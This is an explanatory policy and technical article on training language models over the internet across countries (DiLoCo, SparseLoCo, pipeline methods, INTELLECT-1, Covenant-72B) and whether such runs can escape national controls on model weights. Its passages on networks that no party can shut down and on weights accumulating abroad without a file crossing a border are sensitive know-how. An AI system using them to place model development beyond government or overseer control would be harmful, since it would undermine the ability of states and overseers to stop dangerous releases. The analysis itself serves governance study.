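# Decentralized cross-border AI training and national controls on model weights

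## Model weights, national controls and the claim that training can avoid them

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. In a process called training, a computer program adjusts these numbers over weeks or months as the model processes a huge body of text. Anyone who has the full set of weights can run the model and change it.

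Developers used to train language models in one large data centre. Since 2024, several startups have instead trained them over ordinary internet connections, on computers in different countries with different owners. Meanwhile, the US government has begun to treat the weights of the most capable models as something to keep from foreign rivals, much as it treats advanced chips. These developments raise the question of whether people in different countries can build and publish a powerful model that no state's controls on weights can stop.

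### Weights, copies and the size of a training run

A model's weights are stored as a file. At two bytes each, 10 billion weights take up about 20 gigabytes, less than many video games. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model (a closed model), while others post it for anyone to download (an open-weight model). A company can withdraw a closed model by switching off the service, but it can't withdraw an open one because every download is a complete copy that works without the publisher. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls such releases irreversible. People who hold a copy can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained in, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem. One measure of how much a release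 matters is its "marginal risk", the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. The chips take a batch of text, predict each next piece of it, and calculate how to change every weight so that the predictions would have been slightly better. They apply these changes, share them so that all the chips work from the same numbers, and move on to the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre exchange these updates several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needed about 235,000 updates.

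Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run is the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they spend. For a plain language model a rough formula is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

For each token (a word or a piece of one), training takes about six operations per weight, two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out the correction. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, has ten billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

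Lawmakers have also used FLOP to set thresholds for AI models. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball notes that President Biden's executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, both set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times the computation used to train INTELLECT-1. Such thresholds are based on the idea that more computation tends to produce a more capable model. Ball thinks this one will not stay useful for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation.

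### What a national weight control tries to prevent

States have long required licences to export listed goods and technologies. They can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, describes how both methods might apply to AI models. A national weight control is a rule of this kind that restricts sending a model's weights abroad, giving foreigners access to them, or publishing them.

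In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models as part of a short-lived framework on the spread of AI. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justifies the control on grounds of national security and foreign policy. Akin Gump's law firm summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, notes that the rule did not cover weights already freely available to the public.

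That exemption follows from how easily a file can be copied. A control on model weights can only work before copying starts, and it works best when one identifiable owner has the weights and a government can order that owner not to share them. But in the most common method of training over the internet, every participating group of chips holds a full copy of the model during training, so the weights may be in several countries long before anyone decides to release them.

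### Three arrangements that go by one name

Writers use "decentralized training" for at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about policy comes from the mixture.

One form of decentralized training is a single company training a model across several of its own sites. Companies do this to get enough electricity. The largest runs had already passed 100 megawatts by 2025, and forecasters expect them to need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. This form of training doesn't weaken control, because one company still owns or rents every chip and a regulator can deal with that company.

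Another arrangement is a pool, in which independent owners, such as companies, universities or private individuals, lend their computers to one training run. An organizer typically chooses the partners and supplies the software. INTELLECT-1 was trained this way.

Anyone with suitable hardware may join a permissionless network without an organizer's approval. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on such a network over ordinary internet links. *Agora* (2026), by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues at the startup Pluralis Research, reports a smaller run of 8.6 billion weights in which 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left over 40 days. Each machine held only part of the model, and the team states that no single party had all the weights. However, services that Pluralis hosted saved checkpoints (copies of the weights at a given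 moment), so Pluralis may have been able to assemble the full model.

The meaning of "decentralized training" shifts easily. Ball's essay defines it as one developer using many data centres, and rejects "distributed" as imprecise because all training on more than one chip is distributed. A reader commented that training on laptops is very different. A sceptic who says that governments can easily watch decentralized training and a builder who says that nobody can switch it off could both be right, because the sceptic may have a dozen technology giants in mind while the builder is thinking of strangers' gaming computers.

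Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed clearer terms in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They define distributed training as training across physically distant pools of computers with a central coordinator, and decentralised training as training on computers that a community provides, without a central coordinator. They also chart models by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. Grok 3 has one party and one location, GPT-4.5 has one party and many locations, and INTELLECT-1 has many of both. The chart shows a question mark for many parties in one location.

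The chart and the definition do not quite match, because INTELLECT-1 had many contributors but also a central organization, Prime Intellect. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge the gap, finding that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized. They distinguish two kinds of centre that tend to survive: a server through which all copies of the model synchronize, and an organization that directs and monitors the machines. A year later, Agora had reduced the first kind a good deal but kept some of the second, through a single program called the Authorizer that admits machines to the run and assigns them their work. It is therefore safer to call a run decentralized when independent parties own the computers, and to ask separately how much one party still directs it.

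### The claim in five premises

The strong claim about these networks is that they let people build and publish a powerful model despite any state's controls on model weights. This claim depends on five premises.

1. A run can go ahead with no single party in charge. If this fails, because some company still admits the participants, maintains the software or decides which contributions count, a government can order that company to stop as it could any other developer.
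2. Such a run can reach a scale that matters. If it cannot, the network may still publish a model, but only one weaker than those already free to download, and the marginal risk is small. The bar here is lower than the frontier. A model that beat the best public weights would be enough to trouble a government that wanted to hold that level of ability back.
3. No state's weight control attaches to the run. If one does attach, for instance because a participant on its territory sends weights abroad during training, then the participants are breaking the law, and the claim shrinks from a gap in the rules to a prediction that people will get away with it.
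4. No court or agency can hold anyone responsible for publishing the weights. If someone does answer for it, the file stays public, but the prospect of a fine or a prison term weighs on whoever considers the next release.
5. Governments have no other means of stopping it. If they do have some, such as control over the supply of chips or pressure on the websites that host the file, a state could lose every legal argument about weights and still prevent the run or blunt its effect.

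Some of the claim's premises matter more than others. If someone is always in charge, or if the networks stay small, there is little left to worry about. If the law applies but the other premises hold, a determined group could still finish its model, and a conviction afterwards would not recover the weights. The premises are also connected, because a run with an obvious organizer is likely to have an obvious defendant.

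The claim that training can avoid national controls also combines two different ways of escaping them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), by Alexander Long of Pluralis, which is developing decentralized training, argues that a network will attract enough computers only if contributors own a share of the resulting model, and that the share has value only if nobody can extract the complete weights. Such a model would never be published as a file. It would resist government control because the network could keep running it as long as enough machines stayed online to hold the pieces, whereas an open-weight release resists control because copies are everywhere. Evidence that one can escape control is therefore not necessarily evidence that the other can.

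### Who presses the claim, and who doubts it

The boldest claims come from people building the networks or investing in them. Long compares Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, with the 0.24 gigawatts that the 350,000 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw, and concludes that a network with the right payments could outgrow any company. Long acknowledges that such a network would be hard to shut down, which the title calls the "No-Off Problem". Participants would all have to withdraw their machines within a short time to halt a dangerous model, and each would lose income by doing so. Outsiders could perhaps ruin a training run by joining it and submitting bad updates, but only while the network's checks on contributions remained imperfect. Long still expects decentralization to lower the overall risk, because training would happen in public and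 changes to the model would need collective consent.

Other builders make stronger claims. Pluralis Research's *Decentralized Training Looms* asserts that no core technical obstacle prevents training by volunteers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents such a protocol as a direct attack on the bottleneck in computing power that makes AI governable. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), the investor Jake Brukhman argues that the winner may not be a state. In June 2026, a day after a US government directive on Anthropic's models, Live Bitcoin News quoted Brukhman on decentralized AI as the answer to unilateral state control. These people have money at stake. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading startups had raised roughly $145 million in venture funding by mid-2025.

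Some policy writers discussed this early, but mostly in relation to computing power rather than weights. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed in the newsletter *Import AI* (2024) that a government can fairly easily track a cloud customer with 5,000 chips, whereas groups with 100 chips each are much harder to follow and might now train a model together. Companies under export controls could pool their hardware in the same way. The following spring, Clark wrote in *Import AI 409* (2025) that AI policy assumes very few developers, an assumption that "loose federations" could upset; the run under discussion had 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe. Ball added that an evader can work out from any threshold exactly how small to make the pieces. More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view of the sceptic Mueller that governing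 AI computation would require total control of distributed computing, which Mueller thinks unrealistic at best. *The Closing Window* (2026) shares the worry about small, unmonitored clusters but lists several possible countermeasures, so it plainly does not accept that such training is impossible to control.

Skeptics focus on scale. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, however many buildings they spread them across, so there are few companies to watch. This answers Ball's version of the problem better than Long's. In the same article, Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, went further and called frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible. Erdil also warned that the newer method of reinforcement learning might change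 this, because chips need to exchange updates less often. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any technique the networks invent, and they regard export controls on chips as still relevant. Even Clark, reviewing Covenant-72B in *ImportAI 449*, judged it "a long way from the frontier" because it was trained on about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a leading model.

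Epoch AI's view at the end of 2025 was more mixed than Erdil's. It judged frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but thought the networks were unlikely to gather enough computers for it this decade. The largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the biggest models of the day, though that amount was growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI also acknowledged that these projects limit which models a regulator can reach wherever enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres. This matters for weight controls even if the networks never catch up.

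## How a model is trained over ordinary internet connections

Inside a data centre, the cables between machines carry about 100 gigabits per second. A home connection may upload 60 or 80 megabits per second, less than a thousandth as much. The main difficulty in training a large model over the internet is therefore the amount of data the machines must exchange, and researchers have found several ways to reduce it. The method used also determines who holds the model's weights during training.

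### Why the usual method fails over slow links

Data parallelism is the standard way to spread training over many chips. Every node holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and processes its own share of each batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each weight. The nodes average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. Eight nodes process eight times as much text as one node in the same time.

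However, the gradient has one value for each of the model's weights, and the nodes have to exchange it after every batch. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on a connection of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits for each of 671 billion weights, one gradient comes to about 21 trillion bits. Sending that much and receiving the same amount would take a node about eight days. Over the model's roughly 235,000 updates, the exchanges alone would take around 5,000 years. Epoch AI also calculated that, to finish each exchange within ten minutes at that speed, a network could train a model of at most about 600 million weights.

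To fit the exchanges into 100 days, the network would have to cut its traffic nearly 20,000-fold. No single technique does that, but engineers get close by having the nodes exchange data less often and send less each time.

### Talking less often

In *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed that each node train alone for hundreds of steps before contacting the others.

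1. Every node starts with the same shared weights, θ. It trains its copy alone for H steps on its own portion of the data, using AdamW, a standard rule for turning gradients into changes. Node i finishes with its own weights, θᵢ.
2. The node subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. The result is the pseudo-gradient, which sums up everything the node changed during the round.
3. The k nodes exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
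4. Each node applies the average to the old shared weights. This is the outer update, and afterwards all the nodes hold the same weights again.

The simplest outer update is θ ← θ − Δ. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, the average is 0.08, and the new shared value is 0.92, which is just the average of the two nodes' results. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total m of past averages that fades by a factor β each round:

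m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here α sets the size of the step. Momentum pushes the weights further in directions on which recent rounds have agreed.

In the main test, eight nodes trained a model of 150 million weights and exchanged pseudo-gradients every 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues compared the result with data-parallel training that used the same computation and text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 and data-parallel training 15.30, although DiLoCo's nodes communicated 500 times less. Making eight times as many ordinary updates lowered perplexity to 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps improved perplexity little, and at 1,000 steps it was only 2.9% higher than at 50. Results were similar whether the nodes trained on similar text or each on a different kind, which is useful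 when the nodes have different owners.

These models were very small, though, at 60 million to 400 million weights, and the largest is less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3. Most of the tests also began from a model already trained conventionally for 24,000 steps, although starting from scratch raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Builders of larger models have used shorter intervals between synchronizations. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized every 100 steps and Covenant-72B's every 30, and *Covenant-72B* treats the longer interval as harmful to quality. DiLoCo also loses efficiency as a network adds replicas.

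Even with 500 steps between exchanges, the run in Epoch AI's example would need more than ten years of transmission. It would require about 470 exchanges, and each would still take eight days because the pseudo-gradient is the same size as the gradient it replaces.

### Sending less each time

Most entries in a pseudo-gradient are small. In SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, each node sends only the largest entries, writes them with very few bits, and saves whatever it left out for later rounds. For node r out of R nodes, one round is:

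Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ ← β·eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

θ ← θ − α · (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) / R

The first line is DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient. In the second, the node adds eᵣ, the unsent remainder from earlier rounds, multiplied by β (Covenant AI set β to 0.95). Top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, Q rounds the kept entries to a few bits, and the node sends the result, sᵣ. In the third, the node stores everything it did not send, including the rounding error. This technique is called error feedback. The last line is the outer update.

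Error feedback ensures that small but steady changes are eventually sent. Suppose a weight's entry is 0.20 in every round and the node sends only entries above 0.50. The stored total is 0.20 after one round, 0.39 after two and 0.57 after three, when the node sends it.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that adding Top-k to DiLoCo without other changes worked badly. They attribute this to the stored remainder already acting as momentum, since both are fading sums of past changes. They tested this on a model of 512 million weights. DiLoCo's final loss (prediction error) was 2.760 with momentum and 2.868 without it. The loss was 2.759 when each node kept its own momentum, and 2.761 when the nodes also deleted the largest entries from that momentum after each round, as error feedback does. SparseLoCo therefore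 drops DiLoCo's momentum and relies on the remainder.

This comparison of the methods uses the same model, with eight nodes and 15 local steps per round for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. Each total is the size of one message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total sent by each node | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
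| DiLoCo | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3.1% of entries | 17.2 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 0.8% of entries | 5.5 MB | 163 | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.1%, the method nearly matches the quality of data-parallel training while using roughly a thousandth of the traffic. At 0.8%, its quality falls slightly below DiLoCo's. Sarfi and colleagues tested models of up to 2 billion weights. Covenant-72B, at 36 times that size, shows that the method can train a large model, but nobody used data-parallel training on a model of the same size with the same data, so how much quality the method loses at that scale is uncertain.

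### The bandwidth arithmetic

Covenant AI divided the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 entries and kept the largest 64 in each. For each kept entry, a node sends the value, rounded to 2 bits, and its position in the block, which takes 12 bits (2¹² = 4,096), so each block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per entry would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. In principle the positions could take only about 7.4 bits each, but the team found that packing them that tightly took too much processing time.

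The full update for a model with 72.7 billion weights is about 290 GB and would take almost six and a half hours to upload at 100 megabits per second. The compressed update is about 2 GB and takes 2.7 minutes.

Downloading takes longer than uploading because each node needs every other node's update. With 20 nodes, each one downloads 19 files of 2 GB, or 38 GB. This takes about 50 minutes at 100 megabits per second, longer than the 20 minutes of computing that Covenant AI allowed per round, and 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Adding nodes increases the size of each node's download but not its upload. At 100 nodes, each would download nearly 200 GB per round. Covenant AI capped the contributions in any round at 20, which also limits the download.

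*Covenant-72B* reports a much lower figure, an average of 70 seconds of communication per round with each peer limited to 110 megabits per second up and 500 down. These numbers are hard to reconcile because a 2 GB upload at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds before any download starts. They would fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. Such speeds would be unusual for a home connection but normal for the peers in this run, each of which had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. If the printed speeds are right, training would still have worked but more slowly, with the machines idle for about a third of the time unless they overlapped the transfers with other work.

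With the same settings of 30 local steps and 146-fold compression, the upload time in Epoch AI's example would fall from thousands of years to about 220 days over the whole run. The example assumes a node training a model of 671 billion weights at 60 megabits per second. Downloading from many peers at that speed would still be impractical, so a run of this size needs a faster connection than a household has, which a better internet contract can provide.

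### Training while the data is in transit

Chips sit idle if they have to wait for an update, even a compressed one. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) rearranged the schedule so that the chips rarely have to wait.

The team divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized the fragments in rotation. With two fragments and 100 local steps, for example, one would synchronize at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still gets 100 steps of local training, but the traffic comes in smaller bursts, one-eighth the size for a model with 24 layers. The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a little later. Finally, the team rounded every entry to 4 bits.

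In a test with two replicas, a model of 1 billion weights and 250 billion training tokens, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data between nodes, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data-parallel training. Both reached a loss of 2.45. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take an estimated 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data-parallel training. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, Streaming DiLoCo kept the chips busy 95% of the time on a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively to do the same. A larger model can need less bandwidth, because each step of computing takes longer and leaves more time for the transfer. The simulations covered only the links between sites, not those within them.

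The parts of the design seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without the fragments. On slow links the overlap barely increased the share of time that the chips spent computing, and training diverged (the error grew out of control) after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper concludes that the fragments keep training stable. Google had released no code, so the team had to write to the original researchers to confirm some details.

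Streaming DiLoCo also keeps all the nodes in step, so one broken machine can hold up the rest. Google addressed this in April 2026 with Decoupled DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and adds a central program called the syncer, which holds the shared weights. The model is split into 24 fragments, and the syncer updates one at each step. It collects that fragment from whichever learners are ready (one was enough to proceed in most of the experiments), waits briefly for others, gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends out the new version. Learners never wait for the syncer. A learner that has crashed copies the weights from a healthy one and rejoins.

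Google simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of data-parallel training that continues without the broken parts. Models of 5 billion weights trained with the two methods scored about the same on standard tests. In Google's simulation, training a model of that size across eight data centres with the chips 95% busy required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for data-parallel training.

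In a real run, eight learners in different parts of the United States also trained a model with 12 billion weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because Google had not reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional, data-parallel run, which any serious project would have done.

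Google also tested rounding the updates to fewer bits. The loss rose by 0.09% at 4 bits, 32% at 2 bits and 83% at 1 bit. SparseLoCo works with 2 bits, probably because its nodes store the rounding errors and send them later.

Decoupled DiLoCo solves problems that volunteer networks also have, such as machines that run at different speeds and participants who drop out. In one test, two generations of Google's chips trained the same model without loss of quality. But Google owned all the machines, and its connections were at least 30 times faster than a typical home upload. A volunteer network using the same design would also need someone to run the syncer.

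### Splitting the model between nodes

All these methods require each node to hold the whole model in memory, plus the optimizer's working data. Douillard and colleagues put this at more than a terabyte for 100 billion weights. Ordinary graphics cards have a small fraction of that, so most home computers can't join data-parallel networks once the model gets large.

The alternative is model parallelism, in which each node holds only part of the model. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) used a form called pipeline parallelism. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a pipeline divides these layers into consecutive stages. A node in the first stage runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to a node in the second, and so on to the end. The corrections then travel back through the stages. Several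 nodes hold identical copies of each stage's layers and average their gradients.

An ordinary pipeline fails if any node drops out, so SWARM builds a new route for every piece of work. Small programs called trainers, which hold no weights, track each node's speed and send it work accordingly. If a node doesn't answer, the trainer sends the work to another node in the same stage. If a stage runs short of nodes, nodes from other stages join it and download its layers. Training continues as long as each stage has at least one working node.

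Slow links matter less for larger models under this arrangement, an effect that Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. If each stage multiplies two n × n matrices, the computing grows with n³, but the result that the stage must send on has only n² entries. Doubling n therefore halves the traffic per unit of computing. Similarly, doubling the width of a language model roughly quadruples the computing in its feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) but only doubles the activations. In data-parallel training, by contrast, the traffic depends on the number of weights, which also quadruples. With these methods and 8-bit compression, the team trained a model on cheap cloud machines with links below 200 megabits per second. The model had 1 billion weights, but its layers reused them, so it needed about as much computing as a model with 13 billion.

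Traffic is still a serious problem at the sizes volunteers have trained so far. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, considers a model with 7.5 billion weights and 32 layers. The activations for a single text of about 4,000 tokens are 67 megabytes, which takes 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is its own stage, one trip through the model takes about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of trips.

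Compressing activations is harder than compressing gradients because each layer works on the output of the one before, so errors build up. Pluralis avoided the errors by changing the model. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025), a method first called Protocol Models, confines the activations to a small set of directions fixed in advance. The next node can then rebuild a vector of thousands of numbers exactly from a few dozen. This cuts traffic by up to 100 times, and the team reports that training over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second matched a data-centre pipeline with 100-gigabit links. A 100-fold cut would reduce the 5 seconds in Snewin's example to 0.05.

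Pluralis then used the method in a public run with more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Snewin reports that nodes left so often that some averaged with only a tenth of their peers, and the copies of a stage diverged. The software compensated by averaging a sample of the weights themselves after every fifth step. New nodes had to download 2.4 GB for each layer before they could help, and they had to start again if this took longer than five rounds. Checks against dishonest participants were weak, and Snewin lists stronger ones as future work.

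### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

The methods described so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of existing text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which suits a scattered network much better. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely.

Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts. The computers that do this don't need to exchange gradients. Each one needs a fairly recent copy of the weights and sends back text, which takes up only tens of kilobytes even for a very long answer. A model of 32 billion weights at 2 bytes each is 64 GB, which takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Epoch AI explains that in the asynchronous version, the computers keep writing with a copy that is two to five updates old while the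 new one arrives.

Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes wrote attempts to train an existing model with 32 billion weights. The company also discarded groups of attempts that had all scored alike, because they didn't show what to change. This shifted still more of the work to the nodes that wrote attempts, which did four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

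Reinforcement learning has to start from a pretrained model, so a network that can do only reinforcement learning depends on someone else's weights, though it could use one of the many open-weight models as its base. Prime Intellect's next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, went back to a centralized set-up, so the method is expected, but not yet shown, to work over the internet at larger scale.

### Who holds the weights during training

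In data-parallel training, including DiLoCo and all its variants, every node holds a complete, current copy of the weights. In SparseLoCo, all the copies are identical after each round. In Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo, they differ slightly at any given moment, but each is a working model. A participant who leaves the training run can keep their copy.

These copies stay current without anyone sending the model again. The nodes start from the same weights and then exchange only updates, from which each node calculates the new model. A node in one country can therefore hold the finished weights although no file containing them crossed the border. Anyone with an old copy and all the later updates could do the same calculation. In the Covenant-72B run, the peers put their updates in online storage that every participant could read. A peer that joins late, however, needs a full copy first.

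Reinforcement learning also usually sends a complete, slightly outdated copy of the model to every computer that generates attempts. A pipeline can instead divide the generation between nodes so that none needs a complete copy, as Prime Intellect did in another project that produced training data.

In model-parallel training, each node needs only the layers of its own stage, so a full set of weights exists in one place only if somebody collects the stages. Pluralis did this to save checkpoints of its public run, copying each stage at about the same time of day because the stages did not advance in step. Unless the software prevented it, a participant with enough machines might also be able to join every stage and assemble the model, because any node that joins a stage downloads that stage's current layers.

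## Who controls a decentralized training run

The claim that training can avoid national controls starts from the premise that a run can go ahead with no single party in charge. Being in charge consists of several powers, which different people can hold:

- choosing the training data and the model's design
- admitting participants
- scoring contributions and selecting the ones that count
- hosting the files that participants exchange
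- paying participants
- stopping the run
- publishing the weights

A government that wants to prevent a release may only need to find one company that can stop the run, even if that company doesn't hold all seven. A company that only chose the data has less to withhold, because the participants already have the data and the software once training starts.

### Four runs and their results

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 between October 10 and November 22, 2024. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to as many as 14, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips in total. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, credit 30 contributors of computing power on three continents.

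In 2025 Nous Research, a company that publishes open-weight models, began training Consilience on its own network, Psyche. The company's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan for 40 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text, 20 times as much text as INTELLECT-1 was trained on.

Pluralis followed in May and June 2026 with Pluralis-8B, the run with 330 machines. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the model trained on 531.8 billion tokens.

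Covenant AI used Bittensor to train Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for computing and other AI work. It keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) ranks Bittensor as the largest decentralized AI project by market value, at about $2.12 billion.

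Covenant AI compared three of these models with models trained in ordinary data centres, using the same tests. One test was MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Where it trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% |
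| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 41.7% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, approved participants | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet, approved participants | 24.2% |

Consilience did no better than guessing in Covenant AI's test, but the version tested had been trained on only 6% of the planned text, so the score is weak evidence of what a finished model could do. INTELLECT-1 scored higher, 37.5%, in Prime Intellect's own test, which gave the model five solved examples before each question. That was slightly above the first LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and well below LLaMA-13B (46.9%), which Meta had trained on the same amount of text.

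Covenant-72B is the only one of the three in the range of a large data-centre model. It beat Llama-2-70B on MMLU after training on about half as much text, but Llama-2-70B did better on five of the six other tests. *Covenant-72B* describes the comparison as uncontrolled because the models were trained on different text.

Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, is also an old standard. Clark wrote that Covenant-72B would have pleased a user in 2023 or 2024 but "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026".

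### Who held each power

| Power | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and design | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Pluralis | Covenant AI |
| Admission | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Pluralis's Authorizer program | Open to anyone with the hardware |
| Selecting contributions | Nodes averaged every update | A program on a blockchain, with checks by other nodes | Authorizer assigned the work | A validator |
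| Exchanging files | Nodes, over a private network | Nodes, mostly directly | Nodes and Pluralis's trainer programs | Cloudflare's storage service |
| Saving or publishing weights | Prime Intellect | Nodes, to the website Hugging Face | Pluralis's servers | Covenant AI |

In all four cases, one company started the run, chose what the model would learn and maintained the software, so none was entirely free of central control. Covenant-72B came closest because participants didn't need approval to join, but a validator still decided whose work entered the model.

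### Choosing the data and the design

The organizer, Prime Intellect, continued to make decisions during the INTELLECT-1 run. About 80% of the way through, it changed the training text to favour material on which the model still made more errors. It raised the share of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, from 55% to 80%, halved the share of computer code and dropped two other collections.

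Covenant AI also intervened in its run. Around step 80,000 it held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. Fewer peers had taken part than expected, so the run needed more time to get through the planned text. At step 110,000 progress had stalled, so the team cut the size of the outer update from 1 to 0.65, and the results then improved. A run with no manager would need another way to make such decisions, such as a vote or a rule written in advance.

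Participants had some freedom to change how they trained the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run with 1.2 billion weights, in which the same team gave participants a basic training program and let them alter it. During the first half of the run, the model improved faster than a conventionally trained one. The team thinks this was because participants were processing more text or tuning their settings to earn more.

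The companies also did the last stage of training themselves. Prime Intellect and a partner, Arcee AI, put INTELLECT-1 through 16 rounds of fine-tuning on examples of good answers and 8 rounds of training on human preferences, then merged the best versions. This raised the model's MMLU score from 37.5% to 49.9%. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model outside the network, on 14.8 billion tokens. Whoever does this stage has a large influence on how the published model behaves, however many people contributed to the weights.

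### Who may join

Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute computing power, but through the company's own platform. *Covenant-72B* describes that run's participants as whitelisted, meaning approved in advance. They included companies such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank many others only by their online handles. An organizer can therefore control who joins without the public learning who took part.

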